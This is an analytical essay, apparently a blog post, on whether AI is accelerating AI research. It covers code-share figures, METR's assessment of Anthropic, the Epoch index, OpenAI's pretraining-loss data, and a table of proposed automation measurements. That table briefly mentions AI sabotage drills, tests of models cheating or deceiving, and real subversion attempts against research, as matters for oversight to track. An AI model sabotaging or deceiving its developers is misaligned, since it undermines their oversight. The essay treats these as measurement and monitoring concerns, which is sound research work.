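The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. The share tripled while the capability index stayed on its old trend. Huxiu puts the share at Anthropic and OpenAI at 80–90%, close to Google DeepMind's, so differences in the share can't explain why the three companies' results differ so much.

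Koray Kavukcuoglu said in November that AI help was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent progress, which seems to contradict the October report. According to The News International, he meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. The two statements could both be true if the pace changed after September, or if AI is making up for ideas getting harder to find. US maize yields rose steadily for decades while research on maize seed grew more than twentyfold, but the steady rise doesn't mean the extra research achieved nothing.

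### Pull requests, releases and downloads

Two studies of ordinary software companies show that a large increase in coding can lead to only a small increase in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (another name for merge requests) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

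The results are compatible because the studies measured different stages. In breeding terms, a pull request is a candidate, a release is closer to a completed round of selection, and downloads are closer to true value.

Suppose that coding became 2.8 times as fast and that each release contains as much code as before. If f is the share of the work that stays fixed, a 30% rise in releases means that

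1 / (f + (1 − f) / 2.8) = 1.3

which gives an f of about 64%. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Alternatively, developers may be writing more code for each release, about 2.2 times as much on these figures.

Discussing Anthropic's code output, Kwa argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much code people can usefully write as well as how many projects they can finish. If coding takes half of a project's time, instant coding can at most double the number of finished projects, and so at most double the code they need. If code output rises much more than that, people have probably sped up other stages too, or are writing code that adds little.

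An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes this inside a company. Pull requests and commits increase, then someone asks why items that were in progress six weeks ago still aren't finished. Product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures take as long as before, so faster coding leaves more work waiting for them. This account is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the 30% figure.

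The evidence on quality is mixed. The developers He and colleagues followed did not have more of their changes reversed, but Scientific American describes a report by DORA, a research programme on software teams, that links greater use of AI to more rollbacks and emergency patches after release. If more of the changes that pass review turn out to be bad, accuracy (r) has fallen. Rollback counts include only conspicuous failures, not harmless changes that nobody needed.

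Extra compute for training models can't directly explain these results. Management targets can explain part of the first one, because developers who must double their pull requests can split one change into two.

For an AI company, a jump in pull requests would mean that the coding stage takes less time. It would also mean higher selection intensity (i) if the company has enough chips to test the extra candidates.

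### Anthropic: about twice as fast

METR placed a team equal to about two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Its headline estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

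Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the rise, the pace would have reached 1.18 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is far below the immediate eightfold speed-up in Forethought's median forecast, which assumes AI has replaced every researcher. Some specialists expected less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who made the 20-fold guess about an imaginary automated company, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

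Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A rough calculation supports this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If doubling compute adds as much, and Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch's, the extra 14 points would take three more doublings of compute a year. Training compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so it would have had to grow more than thirtyfold a year instead.

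Part of the rise could still be a one-time jump caused by a larger model. dprkay redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that the data also fit a jump when the company moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR's analysis rules out a jump as the whole explanation. dprkay thinks that compute may explain the jump but not the faster growth, and that AI's contribution is real but smaller than the headline suggests.

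In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may have come from the same improvement that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast that year, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's trend did not change then, but it also steepened by a factor of about two in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

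In the equation's terms, a new training method is like fresh breeding stock. It raises useful variation (σ) by giving researchers new changes to try, even if people do all the work. It would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, because the comparison period then contains much of OpenAI's earlier acceleration. METR also suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A baseline that is too low inflates the later gain, as happened when breeders compared new wheat varieties with older ones that had lost their resistance to disease.

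The dates also suggest that AI did not start the acceleration. Agents have to help with research for some time before a model they helped to build is ready, so they could have started a rise in October 2025 only if they were already useful well before then. METR thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute behind each, which are needed to test nostalgebraist's explanation. The assessment also reports no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, neither σ nor compute was holding Anthropic back much in autumn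 2026, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI, rather than compute, is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling alone is not evidence of compounding. The rate of genetic gain in US dairy cattle roughly doubled after genomic selection was introduced, then stayed at about the new rate.

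### The public index

Epoch AI publishes the original index, so anyone can check whether the best score from any company has been rising faster. That score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows some of the record scores. The last score comes from *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, and the last column is calculated from the dates and scores.

| Model | Date | Score | Points per year since the row above |
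|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 23 |

At 14 points a year, the best score would have reached about 168 by November, so the actual best score was 6 points above the trend. The rate since March was 1.5 times the rate over the previous eleven months, close to the 1.4 times that METR found for all developers.

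This calculation depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Pro's true score, for which Epoch gives an interval of 156.1 to about 161. Progress since March was 2.1 times as fast as before if the score was 156.1, but only 1.1 times as fast if it was 161.

Compute could also explain much more here than at Anthropic. The extra 8 points a year amount to fewer than two doublings of compute, which one unusually large training run could supply. The index doesn't adjust for compute, so we can't tell from a score whether a company improved its recipe or trained a bigger model.

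### OpenAI: loss falls seven times as fast

The most dramatic figure comes from data that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and

loss = average of −ln(probability)

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for loss. Lower is better.

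OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

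Ordinary growth in compute can't produce a sevenfold acceleration. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute removes a fixed fraction of the remaining loss above a floor, so growing compute at a steady rate should lower the loss by less each year. A sevenfold acceleration from compute alone would need at least seven times as many doublings a year. A company that had been increasing its compute fourfold a year would have to increase it about 16,000-fold a year instead.

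However, a backlog of research could produce the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years beforehand. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips that it could have used earlier. gw does not insist that this happened, but considers it the explanation that alternatives have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

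gw's explanation fits the numbers surprisingly well. Loss fell by 0.022 × 4 = 0.088 over the four years from 2022 to 2025. Suppose all of that fall came in two good years, at 0.044 a year, and none in the other two. Recovering the two lost years would lower the loss by another 0.088, and nine months of progress at 0.044 a year would lower it by 0.033. The total is 0.121, close to the 0.117 expected from nine months at the new rate. This is a crude check, because it assumes that the company could recover everything it had missed and that loss falls in a straight line. If gw is right, the loss should have been nearly flat for about two years before the break, and the rapid fall should soon end.

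A similar jump could occur in cattle breeding. If a company stored semen from better and better bulls for two years without using any of it, its herd would make no progress, then improve suddenly once the semen was used. The jump would come from closing a long outer loop, and would be a poor guide to the rate of gain afterwards. AI could also have helped, by raising i or r, but the loss data can't show by how much.

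Capability gains sped up far less than the fall in loss did. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose at 13 points a year between April 2025 and March 2026. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, which works out at about 22 points a year. That is about 1.7 times the earlier rate, while loss fell seven times as fast as before. The scales differ, and a small fall in loss may be worth more at some levels than at others, but a sevenfold faster fall in loss clearly does not mean sevenfold faster progress.

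In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, questions loss as a measure for related reasons. He was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. He also argues that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

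Loss is a stand-in trait, like a drone image of a wheat plot. OpenAI can measure it very precisely, but it may correlate only modestly with useful ability, especially when the test text is all code from one company. Kaplan's warning about gaming has a parallel in maize breeding, where selecting on a DNA score seemed to make the score less accurate.

### Fourteen proposed measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to track how far AI has automated AI research, how that affects progress, and whether people can still oversee it. They did not design the measurements with the breeder's equation in mind, so the last column is an inference about which term each one would help reveal.

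| Measurement | What it records | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI performance on tasks such as replicating papers and choosing ideas | r, quality of candidates |
| Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | The same, with a human baseline |
| Sabotage drills | Share of deliberate sabotage that a company's oversight catches | r |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models cheat, deceive or sabotage | r |
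| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Total gain, adjusted for compute |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | L, roughly |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI takes part in choosing projects, training runs and releases | L and r |
| Time tracking | How researchers divide their hours | L |
| Later checks on AI work | Share of code and analyses with defects, by level of oversight | r |
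| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | r |
| Staff numbers | How many researchers a company has, and how their performance varies | i |
| Use of compute | How chips are shared among research activities | i and r |
| Compute's share of spending | Compute costs as a percentage of research costs | i, weakly |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | L |

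Compute efficiency is the closest equivalent to the unselected dairy herd. If a company needs half as much compute as last year to reach the same score, its recipe has become twice as good by that measure, however many chips it has bought since. A series of such figures for Anthropic or OpenAI would show whether their recipes began to improve faster in 2025 or 2026, but not whether people or AI made the improvements.

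Figures on compute use would also help, because they could show whether a company was running more but smaller experiments, giving up some selection accuracy (r) for higher selection intensity (i).

L is harder to measure than the number of entries in the table suggests. Time-tracking software would record the hours researchers spend coding, analysing or reviewing, but not the three days an experiment might wait for chips. Permission lists would show where agents have to stop for approval, but not how long they wait. Surveys are easy to run but unreliable. In May 2026 METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and criticised its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

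Several of the other measurements can be interpreted in more than one way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that falling staff numbers or a rising share of spending on compute could be signs of automation. But a company whose researchers become more productive may hire more of them, and any company that buys a lot of chips will see compute's share of spending rise. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the measurements together. For example, if AI took part in more of the important decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

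The tests of research ability are a start on measuring r. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts, and *TasteVal* now measures similar skills. Later checks on AI work would show what share of accepted changes turned out to be faulty. Neither the tests nor the checks would show how many good ideas a company had rejected because a small experiment gave a misleading result.

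Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would hide differences between companies, which matter here because Anthropic's trend and OpenAI's seem to have steepened at different times. A company could also report all 14 measurements without revealing how much its candidates differ in true value, how well its small experiments predict full-scale results, or how long it takes for one generation of models to help build the next.
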